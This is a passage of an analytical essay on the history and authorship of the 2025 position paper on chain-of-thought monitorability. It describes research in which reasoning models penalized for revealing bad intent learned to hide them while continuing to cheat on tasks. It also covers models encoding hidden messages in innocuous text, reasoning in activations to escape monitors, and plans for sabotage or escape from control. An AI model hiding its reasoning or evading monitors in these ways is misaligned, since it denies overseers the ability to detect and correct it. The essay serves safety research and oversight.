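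These recollections can't establish who gets credit for being first, because that depends on public statements. Shah worked at a competitor, so he knew opinions inside OpenAI only from talking to people there, and he gave no dates. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, but he had read Shah's account before he agreed with it. Neither comment shows who at OpenAI had the idea first or whether that person had read Lanham.

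Three published documents count against the simple story that everyone favored process supervision until OpenAI's 2025 experiment. They are good evidence of what their authors believed, but weaker evidence of what most people in the field believed. OpenAI was also large enough that some of its staff may have been recommending process supervision for mathematics while others were arguing against training the CoT.

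### Kokotajlo's case for leaving the reasoning alone

Kokotajlo studied philosophy and worked at two research organizations before he joined OpenAI. He writes that he quit because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time it builds artificial general intelligence. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the development of AI, and he signed the position paper.

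In March 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that people in internal discussions had long suspected that training bad thoughts out of the CoT would produce hidden bad thoughts. He dated this suspicion to "since '23 when I was talking about it, and probably before". Another commenter credited him with making the point since 2023. Kokotajlo therefore claims to have argued for the idea early, but not to have invented it. A comment in a later discussion, probably also his, cites Ajeya Cotra's July 2022 report for the reasons why penalizing bad thoughts would end badly. Cotra had argued that training may teach a model to do whatever earns approval from the people scoring it.

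His fullest early public version of the argument seems to be a November 2024 post, written with Abram Demski, that proposes splitting an AI system into two models. The "Shoggoth" does the reasoning, and the "Face" reads that reasoning and writes the answer. If one model writes both the CoT and the answer, training it to give polite, inoffensive answers may make the CoT polite too. With two models, developers can train the Face to be pleasant and leave the Shoggoth's reasoning alone. A third component paraphrases the reasoning to remove any messages hidden in its wording.

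Besides warning developers, the proposal offers them a way to have both pleasant answers and frank reasoning. Kokotajlo mainly wanted the frank reasoning for research. In March 2025 he explained that it would let people study how a model's training and written rules relate to the thinking that results. He called the period a "golden era" in which people could mostly tell what AI systems were thinking, and he wanted companies to extend it.

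If Kokotajlo remembers correctly, he was making the case inside OpenAI about a year after Lanham's post. His November 2024 proposal came more than two years after the post and two months after OpenAI published a similar policy.

### OpenAI's announcement of o1

OpenAI hid o1's full chain of thought from users and explained why in its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, on 12 September 2024. It wrote that a hidden chain of thought "presents a unique opportunity for monitoring models", provided that the chain of thought is faithful and legible. For example, OpenAI might later want to check it for signs that a model was manipulating the user. OpenAI said the model had to be free to express its thoughts in unaltered form for this to work, so the company could not train the chain of thought to follow its content policies or suit users' preferences.

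The abstract of the position paper, by Korbak and colleagues, begins with almost the same thought, that AI systems that think in human language "offer a unique opportunity for AI safety" because people can monitor their chains of thought for the intent to misbehave. "Unique opportunity" is a common phrase, so its reappearance isn't proof of copying. But six of the signatories worked at OpenAI, and the announcement of o1 was among the most widely read documents in the field. The announcement contained claim A and much of claim C ten months before the joint paper.

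OpenAI was explaining its own decision, and it did not ask other developers to do the same. It also listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the CoT, since rivals could train their own models on it. Outsiders can't tell how much the safety argument influenced the decision. Korbak and colleagues take no position on whether companies should show users the CoT, partly because doing so might create pressure to make it "look safe". OpenAI had a similar concern. It did not want to show users an unaligned CoT or train the CoT to look better.

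OpenAI made the earliest known public statement by a developer that it would leave the CoT untrained in order to monitor it. Lanham had left such training open as an option, but OpenAI ruled it out, at least for policy compliance and user preferences. This was closer to what many researchers were recommending by 2025.

### The experiment of March 2025

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI provided the evidence in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalized a model too strongly for what its chain of thought revealed, it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

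They recommended against applying strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of the most capable reasoning models. They hoped future research would find ways to train the CoT without losing an effective way to monitor models. Until then, they thought the small gain in performance might not be worth that loss.

Five of the nine authors signed the position paper four months later: Baker, Aleksander Madry, Wojciech Zaremba, Jakub Pachocki and David Farhi. Only one other person from OpenAI signed it. The position paper's warning about training the CoT directly therefore partly repeated what some of its own authors had recently shown.

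Other future signatories responded to the experiment at once. *The Most Forbidden Technique* quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who thought the most important finding was that training against a fixed monitor will probably produce a model that cheats in secret. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that it was probably better not to train against the CoT, but he worried that people were treating this as a complete solution, when a sufficiently clever deceptive model could choose not to reveal its deception in its CoT. Korbak and colleagues include a version of Hubinger's point among the limitations they list.

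Few of these people were surprised. Mowshowitz wrote that he had already assumed roughly this result, and that the main news for him was that OpenAI had done the work and reacted sensibly. Kokotajlo was pleased that OpenAI had proved the suspicion in a realistic setting, and more pleased that it had published a recommendation. Baker and colleagues deserve the credit for the demonstration, but the reactions of the people who followed the subject most closely suggest that the warning was already familiar.

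A rule against training on the CoT is easy to break by mistake. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that in some of its training runs, the language models scoring a reasoning model could read its CoT. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* points out that Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models, including Opus 4.6. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis that its accident had not damaged monitorability, so a little pressure on the CoT does not always have the effect that Baker and colleagues found.

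Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is more critical. It warns that a misleading CoT could make deliberate misbehavior look like an honest mistake. If a developer used misleading CoTs to start training the next model, that model might also learn to obscure its reasoning.

### Pressure that reaches the reasoning indirectly

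A developer can change the CoT without scoring it, and Baker and colleagues noted one way this might happen. If a monitor reveals that a model is exploiting a flaw in its training tasks, the developer will naturally fix it. After many rounds, the only flaws left may be those the model exploits without mentioning them in its CoT. Baker and colleagues had found no evidence of this effect but thought people should study it. The researcher known as davidad summarized the problem in a short dialogue in which Frog seals the CoT off from the training signal, and Toad points out that there is still selection pressure.

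Korbak and colleagues repeat this concern and also warn that training on a model's answers can affect its CoT, since the same weights produce both. They add that if companies show the CoT to the people who rate a model's answers, the ratings may reward agreeable reasoning.

Kokotajlo had anticipated the problem of shared weights when he proposed separate models for the reasoning and the answer. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note from shortly after the position paper, then showed in simple test environments that training a model against a monitor that sees only the final output can make the CoT less revealing too. The researchers suggested that the model might learn a general habit of writing things that look safe. They also noted that the answer comes after the CoT, so a safe-looking CoT makes a safe-looking answer more likely, and training will reward both.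 They proposed separate models to counter the general habit, and credited Kokotajlo.

One reader of the position paper thought it understated this threat. People could easily get Claude to reason in Spanish about a question in English, which would be strange if training had shaped the CoT only to reach correct answers. Another reader replied that developers usually train models to follow instructions before outcome-based training, which gradually pulls the CoT away from ordinary helpful behavior but is likely to leave some of it intact.

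### Drift away from English

The idea that rewards can pull a language model away from ordinary language is older than CoT monitoring. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained two programs to bargain with each other and found that the programs' language began to diverge from human language if both kept learning. The researchers dealt with this by holding one program fixed.

Korbak and colleagues cite two later studies. Lazaridou and colleagues (2020), who wanted AI agents to communicate with people, had them play a game in which one agent describes a picture and another picks it out. Rewards for success could change the meanings and structure of the agents' language, so the researchers classified the kinds of drift and proposed ways to measure them. Tomasz Korbak was first author of the other study, from 2022, three years before he led the position paper. He and his coauthors compared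 ways of adapting a language model to a new goal without destroying what it had already learned.

Both studies support the claim that drift can happen, but neither was about a model's written reasoning or about catching misbehavior. In August 2022, the reader of Lanham's post who predicted such drift also saw that it would matter for oversight. Uesato and colleagues made a more general version of the argument in November 2022. The people who wanted to train the reasoning had therefore identified this threat well before the position paper.

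The release of o1 made the question practical. Soon afterward, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, joked that you can tell developers are doing reinforcement learning properly when models "cease to speak English in their chain of thought". Demski quoted the remark in *o1 is a bad idea*, a November 2024 post. He argued that o1's training rewarded any pattern that led to better answers. This might improve the readable reasoning, but it might also encourage the model to prompt itself in subtle ways, and in principle the model could learn a new internal language. Demski saw outcome-based training as the danger, while Kokotajlo thought it was acceptable as long as nobody also trained the CoT to look nice.

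The early signs of drift were mild. One CoT that OpenAI published in March 2025 includes the line "Many details. Hard." and drops small words throughout. One reader took this as a step toward hidden messages, but another had seen language models drop words the same way before any such training. One of the position paper's authors pointed out under its announcement that nobody rewards reasoning models for good grammar, but most of them write grammatically by default. The author accepted that pressure to be brief could change this. Developers have a reason to apply that pressure, because every word of a CoT costs money. Shorter CoTs would be harder to monitor even if they stayed grammatical, since OpenAI later found that longer CoTs are easier to monitor.

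In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), Roger and Greenblatt trained language models to encode reasoning steps in text that looked ordinary to a human reader, which improved the models' performance. They also found that paraphrasing the text could remove nearly all of the hidden information. Because they deliberately taught the models to do this, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce encoded reasoning, but they argued that this would become more likely as models improved. Both later signed the position paper.

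### Reasoning without text

A developer could also build a model that doesn't need to write its reasoning down. An ordinary language model does a fixed amount of computation, picks a word, and repeats with that word added to the text. Later steps can still use stored results from the model's layers, but picking a word reduces the final activations to that one choice. Hao and colleagues (2024) removed the word-picking step from part of the reasoning by feeding the model's final activations straight back in as input, so it could reason for several rounds without choosing any words.

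Geiping and colleagues (2025) instead built a model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly before each word. More repetitions let it do more reasoning per word without lengthening the text.

Researchers often call such reasoning "neuralese". The term goes back at least to *Translating Neuralese* (2017), in which Andreas, Dragan and Klein tried to translate the lists of numbers that AI agents had learned to send each other as messages. Dragan signed the position paper eight years later. As with drift, the work that Korbak and colleagues cite for this threat came mostly from people who wanted more capable models. Hao and Geiping showed that such architectures could work, and the safety argument was a separate contribution.

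Kokotajlo was making that argument publicly by March 2025. He expected researchers to discover within a few years that models perform better when they can think in something richer than words. Company executives would then have to give up readable reasoning or fall behind their competitors, unless they coordinated with each other and with governments. He doubted they would, and expected a race to the bottom. Mowshowitz was less sure the technology would go this way. He thought a company might profit from paying much more for computation to get a model whose reasoning it could check, because customers would pay for reliability.

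Kokotajlo was probably not the first to see the danger. It follows almost directly from Lanham's idea of using fewer layers, since an architecture that adds layers of unwritten reasoning does the reverse. But Lanham was designing a model that would be easier to oversee, and she did not predict that companies would move in the other direction.

Some arguments that models are safe now depend on whether that prediction comes true. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets out how a developer might use monitoring to make such an argument. The developer would show that the model lacks dangerous abilities without a CoT, and that a monitor can detect any dangerous ability the CoT gives it. A model that reasons well in its activations could fail the first test even if its CoT were honest. According to a more recent post, *What is the right way to do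 a ban on neuralese*, current risk reports rely heavily on a similar argument, that models still struggle to plan sophisticated sabotage without discussing the details in their CoT.

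## What the 2025 paper added

A company that says its model can't plan sophisticated sabotage without writing about it is relying on claim B, that hard tasks force models to do some of their reasoning in readable text. Korbak and colleagues gave this idea a name and a clear diagram, but Fabien Roger, one of the signatories, had published most of the argument more than two years earlier. Korbak and colleagues added more to claim D, because they seem to have been the first to publicly ask all leading developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when making decisions.

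### Why long reasoning passes through text

A Transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through the same stack of layers from bottom to top. Each layer can use the output of the layer below, both for the current token and for earlier ones. Information can therefore move up the stack and forward along the text, but not back down the stack.

This limits how many steps a model can take in a row when each step needs the result of the one before. For example, a model might have three layers, each able to square a number and keep the last two digits. Someone asks it to start from 3 and do this ten times. The bottom layer gets 9, the middle layer gets 81, and the top layer gets 61 (from 6,561). No layers remain, so the model has to write 61 into the text, where the bottom layer can read it and continue. The model writes 81 after the sixth squaring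 and 41 after the ninth, then answers 81.

A CoT monitor would see those three written numbers. The model would still need them even if it had more text to look back at, because extra tokens let it do more work in parallel but don't extend the longest chain of steps it can carry out.

A shortcut would remove the need, though. From the second squaring on, the results repeat every four steps, so a model that had learned the pattern could skip to the answer. Computer scientists suspect that harder versions of the problem have no such shortcut. Claim B is therefore about tasks that need many steps in a fixed order, which aren't always the tasks people find difficult. For example, recalling an obscure fact can be hard for people but may take a model very few steps.

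Lanham had already relied on the limit in August 2022, when she suggested building models with fewer layers. In a March 2023 blog post, *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, Roger applied it to the models that companies were likely to build anyway. He proposed that the first AI systems able to do every kind of intellectual work would have language models at their core. He also proposed that these models would be unable to find an effective plan to defeat humanity in one pass through their layers, and that they would do their complex reasoning in English text.

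Roger expected these models to have fewer than 2,000 layers if they arrived before 2030. He estimated that a person needs more than 100,000 steps in a row to find a complex deceptive plan, since finding one takes minutes and a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire. He also estimated that a model that writes 4,000 tokens can take 400 times as many steps as one that only reads them, even if just one token in ten is useful. He admitted that brains may be less efficient than trained networks, in which case a few thousand steps could be enough.

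Roger gave his hypotheses about a 20% chance of being true, assuming such systems arrived before 2030. Korbak and colleagues could be more confident about current models, because by 2025 the leading ones reasoned at length in English. Roger listed Lanham's proposal among the work closest to his own, and reused a diagram of the steps from his November 2022 post, *By Default, GPTs Think In Plain Sight*. He is the earliest person known to have set out all of claim B, though others had seen parts of it before him.

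### What the mathematics establishes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, worked out what a Transformer can compute with and without a CoT. Their model keeps the same number of layers as its problems get longer, and stores every number to a fixed precision. Without a CoT, it can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, meaning those that a circuit of simple logic gates can solve in a fixed number of stages, however many gates each stage contains.

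With T steps of CoT, the model can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. Roughly, it can work out one gate at a time, write down the result, and read it back when a later gate needs it. But if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, the model still can't get beyond AC⁰.

Li and colleagues also trained Transformers on four tasks. One task, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, can be done in parallel, and a shallow model can manage it without a CoT. The other three, including repeated squaring, seem to need many steps in a row. For these, models with a CoT needed only a few layers, while models without one needed a huge number or failed completely.

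William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal had reached related results in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). They showed that a CoT adds little power if its length grows logarithmically with the problem's length, but substantially more on sequential problems if it grows linearly. The position paper cites only Li and colleagues for the mathematics, so readers who follow its references will miss this earlier work.

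These theorems describe what some possible model could compute as problems grow without limit. They give no numbers for any particular model, and they would hold equally well if the CoT were in a private code instead of English.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) supplied figures for the argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, and they cite the position paper for it. Lindner and Shah are also signatories of the position paper. They define opaque serial depth as the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can carry out between one readable step and the next. It is at most 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models they examined and at most 11,662 for the largest. Nobody knows how many operations a dangerous plan takes, so nobody can conclude from these limits that one won't fit.

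The measure is more useful for comparing architectures. Suppose a 30-layer model produces 1,000 thoughts before it answers. If every thought is a written token, no hidden chain passes through more than 30 layers. If the model instead carries hidden information from each token to the next, as recurrent networks do, the longest chain is about 1,030 steps. If it feeds its final activations back into the bottom layer without writing anything, as Hao and colleagues' model did, the chain can reach 30,000 steps.

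In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) define which outputs count as readable. Text counts if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material, and if nobody has since added new kinds of output or changed what the old ones stand for. Developers can therefore work out a model's opaque serial depth before training begins. But a chain of thought counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth had grown slowly across open models. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who responded to worries about the company's Astra model by saying its depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

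### Having to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues call their version of claim B the *externalized reasoning property*. They write that on sufficiently difficult tasks, Transformers "must use chain of thought as a form of working ...", and that people can understand this CoT by default. The mathematics supports the part about working memory, but the part about people understanding the CoT rests on the vast amount of human writing that a model learns from before any reinforcement learning.

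Korbak and colleagues point out that the property doesn't guarantee monitorability. A model may write down some of its reasoning and keep the incriminating part in its activations, and future models may not have the property at all. It is also an open question whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. Korbak and colleagues thought sabotage and escape from a developer's control probably do, because both involve planning ahead and avoiding detection.

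They also separated two reasons why a model might reveal its plans. *Necessity* means that the model can't complete the task without writing out its reasoning. *Propensity* means that it could keep quiet but tends to write anyway. The hypothetical coding model that announced it would store twelve prices was showing propensity, because the trick takes so little thought that the model didn't need to write it out. A monitor can catch misbehavior that a model reveals out of habit, but if the model didn't need to write, an innocent-looking CoT is poor evidence that the model is safe. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how much of the existing evidence for CoT monitoring came from necessity rather than propensity. In his talk about the paper, Korbak added that models often fail to keep information out of their CoTs even when told to.

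Days before the position paper came out, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind posted *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They distinguished tasks that a model can't do without a CoT from tasks where the CoT may only justify an answer the model has already reached. Earlier researchers had shown cases where CoTs failed to reveal what influenced a model. The team argued that those failures came from tasks where the model didn't need its CoT. They found that on tasks hard enough to require a CoT, models had to reveal their reasoning and struggled to get past a monitor.

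Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and Rohin Shah worked on both papers, so the few days between the two papers are weak evidence of who had the idea. The Google DeepMind paper deserves the credit for the distinction because its authors built experiments around it. Korbak and colleagues cite those experiments as examples of how to test monitors but don't mention them when explaining necessity. Their own contribution was to pair necessity with propensity and to say how much confidence each justifies.

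Neither team was the first to have this idea. A commenter on the April 2025 post *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful* made the same objection to a new study of unfaithful CoTs, pointing out that the hidden reasoning in the study was simple enough to fit into a single pass through the model. They hoped CoT monitoring would work for reasoning too long to fit, such as working out how to act against people without getting caught.

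Later work has shown that a CoT can omit something that influenced the answer, even when the model needs the CoT to reach that answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models difficult medical cases and measured how much a single fact, such as the patient's sex, affected the diagnosis. If a model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers the model gave with it. They then looked only at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a CoT. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in those cases, and the CoTs almost never mentioned that influence.

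A model may need the CoT to compare lab results and reach a diagnosis, but not to adjust for the patient's sex, which it can do in a single pass. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when a model has to spend many passes in a row on what the monitor is meant to detect, but they have not tested this. They think Emmons and Jenner's team probably did test such tasks, which would explain that team's better results. A small adjustment to a diagnosis is also very different from a long plan to escape. The medical results are evidence against the idea that a necessary CoT is always monitorable, but Korbak and colleagues had been careful not to claim that.

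A bigger threat to claim B is that models are getting better at reasoning without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues warned that as this happened, fewer tasks would have the externalized reasoning property. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) says that by October 2026 such gains were already casting doubt on the future of CoT monitoring. Claim B could stop being true of many dangerous tasks even if companies never adopt a new architecture.

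### What the signatories asked developers to do

For claim D, Korbak and colleagues asked the companies building the most advanced models to develop standard evaluations of monitorability, with help from other researchers. They asked the companies to publish the results, methods and limitations in system cards, unless the evaluations turned out to have no safety value. They also asked them to use the scores when deciding what to train and deploy.

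They gave examples of such decisions. A company might consider whether to go ahead with an architecture that has no monitorable CoT, and explain its choice in the system card if it deploys the model. If monitorability falls during training, the company might go back to an earlier saved version. But if process supervision made a model much better aligned and only slightly less monitorable, the company might reasonably accept that tradeoff.

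Parts of this had been proposed before. Lanham's plan had started with tests of whether a model's reasoning was authentic, and Baker and colleagues had advised developers not to train the CoT too hard. In early 2025, Anthropic included ways to detect and ensure faithful CoTs in a published list of research it wanted to see. But a request for more research puts no pressure on a company to act on the findings, and Baker and colleagues' advice covered only one way of losing monitorability. Asking every leading developer to publish its scores and act on them appears to have been new in July 2025.

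The requests were mild. A company could publish a bad score, explain why it went ahead anyway, and still have done everything the signatories asked. Such mild requests may have made it easier for people at rival companies to agree.

Researchers have since built several of the tests on the signatories' list. One suggestion was to have a second model grade how readable a CoT is. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues did this in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025). Their grader gives each CoT two marks from 0 to 4, one for *legibility* (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and one for *coverage* (whether the CoT contains all the reasoning the person would need to reach the answer). On hard problems that the models got right, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 99% on both, and the lowest score among the five models was about 95%. These are good results for ordinary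 use, but the researchers did not test whether a model could hide its reasoning on purpose.

Another suggestion was to test how well models reason without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task that a model can complete with no CoT. The signatories also wanted people to study unusual architectures, as *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) does. DiffusionGemma produces text by diffusion, which revises many words at once. It was about as monitorable as an ordinary Gemma model, even though its CoTs were shorter.

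### From faithfulness to monitorability

The request for evaluations came out of earlier work on faithfulness. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions with prompts that pushed them toward a particular option, for example by suggesting that a wrong answer was right. This influence could change a model's answer without appearing in the reasons the model gave.

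In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (July 2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model needed its reasoning at all. In one experiment, they collected 100 chains of thought for each question from a 175-billion-parameter model. They cut each one off after every sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. If the model gave the same answer after reading none of its reasoning, or only the first sentence, it had probably settled on that answer before it wrote the rest.

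The CoT changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% on three sets of science questions. It raised the model's algebra score from 28% to 43%, while the model scored 96% on the easiest science questions with or without a CoT.

Two years before the position paper, Lanham and colleagues suggested that the model may have relied on its CoT in algebra because it was bad at algebra without one. This is the idea of necessity. Their evidence for it was mixed, because the model's answers to logic questions also depended heavily on the CoT, even though the CoT improved its score there by only one percentage point.

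Later writers have sometimes misreported the finding that larger models were less faithful on most tasks, and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) states the opposite. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham and colleagues (2024) reproduced the trend with other models under specific conditions. But once they corrected for models' preferences for certain answer choices, the faithfulness score closely followed accuracy, so they doubted that it measured faithfulness.

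Korbak and colleagues also objected that most faithfulness tests used simple questions and that none could separate necessity from propensity. The truncation test also measures something that may not matter for monitoring. A model could depend completely on a CoT written in a code that nobody can read. Another model's CoT could have no effect on its answer, yet plainly reveal that the model was cheating.

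In evaluations it published in December 2025, OpenAI gave a monitor the model's CoT and checked whether the monitor could correctly predict something about the model's behavior. In some tests, derived from Turpin and Michael's, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to find evidence of that change in the CoT. In others, the monitor has to work out which of the few possible solutions to a math problem the model used. A third group uses behavior that researchers can check for themselves, such as cheating on a coding task.

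OpenAI also found a trade-off of the kind the signatories wanted companies to consider. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match the ability of a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

Baker and colleagues used the phrase "monitorability tax" in March 2025 for what a developer gives up by not training the chain of thought directly. Theirs is the earliest known use of "monitorability" for chains of thought, but by 2006 computer scientists were already using the word to describe whether someone watching a program run could tell if it was obeying a rule. Emmons and colleagues credit Baker and colleagues with arguing for a shift from faithfulness to monitorability. The position paper, which has Baker among its senior authors, then used the word in its title.

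The new word was useful because anyone with the right test cases can count how often a monitor is correct. Nobody can directly check whether a CoT matches a model's internal process, because nobody can fully read that process. In August 2025 the nonprofit METR made a similar change of question in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, asking whether CoTs contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. Its experiments suggested that CoTs might.

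The idea of monitorability is older than the term. When Lanham asked for "authentic" reasoning in 2022, she was already judging a chain of thought by what an overseer could detect. Baker and colleagues should get credit for the term and for arguing that researchers should measure monitorability directly.

### The four claims compared

| Claim | Earliest source found | First demonstration | What the position paper added |
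|---|---|---|---|
| A: reading the reasoning can catch misbehavior | Lanham, August 2022 | Naihin and colleagues, November 2023, with misbehavior that people wrote; Baker and colleagues, March 2025, with real cheating by reasoning models | A lower standard, under which an incomplete CoT can still be useful |
| B: hard tasks force some reasoning into readable text | Roger, March 2023, using a limit that Lanham had noted in 2022 | Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023, and Li and colleagues, 2024, for the mathematics; Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, July 2025, for monitoring | The name "externalized reasoning property", and the pairing of necessity with propensity |
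| C: training or new architectures could end this | Yudkowsky, June 2022, for AI thoughts in general; Lanham, August 2022, for written reasoning | Baker and colleagues, March 2025, for direct training of the CoT | A single list of threats that different people had noticed separately |
| D: developers should measure monitorability and weigh it in decisions | The position paper, July 2025, although Baker and colleagues had given narrower advice in March | OpenAI, December 2025, for measurement on a large scale | The requests to publish scores in system cards and use them in training and deployment decisions |

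## What the author list shows about who did what

The position paper's requests to developers seem to have been new, but the paper has 41 authors, and only five have a distinct place in the author list. Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research come first, with a footnote marking them as equal first authors. Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic come last, as equal senior authors. According to Korbak, he and Balesni wrote the paper and the other three advised them. The paper doesn't describe what the remaining 36 did.

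### The order of the names

Those 36 names run in alphabetical order, from Elizabeth Barnes of METR to Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI. That many names would almost never fall into alphabetical order by chance, so somebody sorted them. *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing* (2012) distinguishes deliberate from accidental alphabetical order, and also covers lists that are only partly alphabetical, like this paper's full list. It found the practice most common in mathematics, the social sciences and the humanities. Machine learning papers more often list people roughly by contribution, so a reader who missed the pattern could easily think Barnes had done far more than Zaremba.

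Korbak and colleagues give an affiliation for every signatory:

| Affiliation | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 |
| OpenAI | 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Apollo Research | 2 |
| Redwood Research | 2 |
| AI Futures Project; Amazon; Center for AI Safety; Magic; Meta; METR; Scale AI; Truthful AI and UC Berkeley; University of Montreal and Mila | 1 each |

The table lists 41 authors. The last row covers nine of them, two of whom gave two affiliations. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic employed 22 of the 41, slightly more than half, and Meta and Amazon had one each. Nobody from a Chinese developer signed, although the paper cites reasoning models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team.

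People in this field also change jobs often. Korbak had left the government institute for OpenAI by 30 November 2025, the date on the web page for his talk about the paper.

Four endorsers are listed under a separate heading, "Expert endorsers": Samuel R. Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Schulman and Sutskever work at two AI companies that had no signatory. All 41 signatories signed as individuals, so the eleven from Google DeepMind were not stating the company's position.

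### Who wrote it

At the end of his talk, Korbak called the paper "a position paper I wrote with Mikita Balesni" and named Baker, Mikulik and Shah as advisers. He has a personal interest in who gets credit, but his account fits the author list, which all the other signatories had the chance to read. The paper's first version also gives only his and Balesni's addresses for correspondence.

The paper's announcement on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, includes four of these five names. It omits Baker's without explanation.

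The comments there also give some idea of how familiar a signatory is with the text and how fully they endorse it. A reader quoted the paper's warning that the CoT of an ordinary prompted model deserves limited trust. Shah replied that he had searched the paper for this sentence without finding it, and that he thought he disagreed with its general direction. Someone else told him it was in the opening paragraph of the first section; a hyphen at a line break seems to have made the search fail. Shah then endorsed the argument in context, though he wished the phrasing were slightly different, and said he was sure the authors would disagree among themselves at this level of detail.

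People forget sentences even in papers they wrote alone, so the exchange is no evidence of how much Shah contributed. But if a senior author had reservations about the wording of the first paragraph, the 36 people in the middle of the author list may not all have endorsed every line. Their names are good evidence that they supported the general argument and the recommendations.

The same discussion contains the only known remark about how people came to be on the list. One reader was encouraged that "all the major actors in AI safety" had signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory, replied that MIRI was notably absent and that, as he understood it, nobody had invited its staff to be coauthors. He gave no source, and nobody else in the discussion, including Shah, confirmed or denied it.

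If Kokotajlo was right, MIRI's absence isn't evidence that it disagreed with the paper. It would also mean that the organizers offered authorship to people they chose, which is a normal way to collect signatures but an unusual way to find authors for a research paper. MIRI had announced a project on readable reasoning in 2021, so the list omits an organization with an early interest in the subject. Tamera Lanham's name is also missing, and a reader can't tell from the list whether she declined, never heard about the paper, or nobody thought to ask her.

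### What a contribution statement would have recorded

Many journals ask for a short statement of what each author did. Neither the first version of the position paper nor the revised one has such a statement, and the references directly follow the conclusion.

The most widely used format for contribution statements is CRediT, the Contributor Role Taxonomy, which has 14 roles. A statement can also mark someone's part in a role as lead, equal or supporting. CRediT became an American national standard in 2022, according to Dublin Core, which maintains standards for describing documents. NISO, the American standards body responsible for CRediT, defines the roles in its *CRediT role descriptors*.

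Eight of the roles, such as Software, Data curation and Funding acquisition, mostly concern experiments, data, equipment or money, and a short position paper would have left most of them blank. The other six would have been informative:

| CRediT role | What it would cover here | Who probably held it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing – original draft | Writing the first full text | Korbak and Balesni, by Korbak's account |
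| Supervision | Guiding the work, including from outside the core team | Baker, Shah and Mikulik, by the same account |
| Writing – review & editing | Comments and revisions | Unknown, perhaps many of the 36 |
| Visualization | The diagram of a Transformer | Unknown |
| Project administration | Coordinating 41 people at 15 affiliations | Unknown |
| Conceptualization | Ideas, and the goals of the paper | Unknown |

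Such a statement would have taken up less space than the affiliations. It would have shown, for instance, whether Fabien Roger or Scott Emmons, who had both already contributed to claim B in their own work, wrote any of the passage on it or only read it and agreed.

The CRediT role closest to originating an idea is Conceptualization, which NISO defines as "Ideas, formulation or evolution of overarching research goals and aims". The definition covers ideas a person brings to a project, even if someone else published them earlier. Korbak could truthfully have claimed the role for seeing that the field needed a joint paper. Anyone who suggested a threat for the list under claim C could have claimed it too, even if a reader of Lanham's post had named the same threat in 2022.

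NISO allows people to use the CRediT roles outside article authorship, so the scheme would have allowed a line crediting Lanham with part of the conceptualization. But publishers use CRediT to describe what their authors did, and expect papers to credit everyone else through citations.

CRediT also has no role for agreeing with a paper. A signatory who read and approved the final text but sent no comments would have had nothing to enter. Empty entries would have shown readers which people were listed mainly to express support. They would not have proved that those people didn't belong on the list, because NISO says the scheme isn't designed to determine authorship.

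### Four ways to divide the credit

Without such a statement, anyone who wants to quantify each signatory's credit has to work from the list of names. People who study scientific publishing have proposed many rules for doing this, but the rules produce very different results here, partly because most of them assume that the order of names is meaningful.

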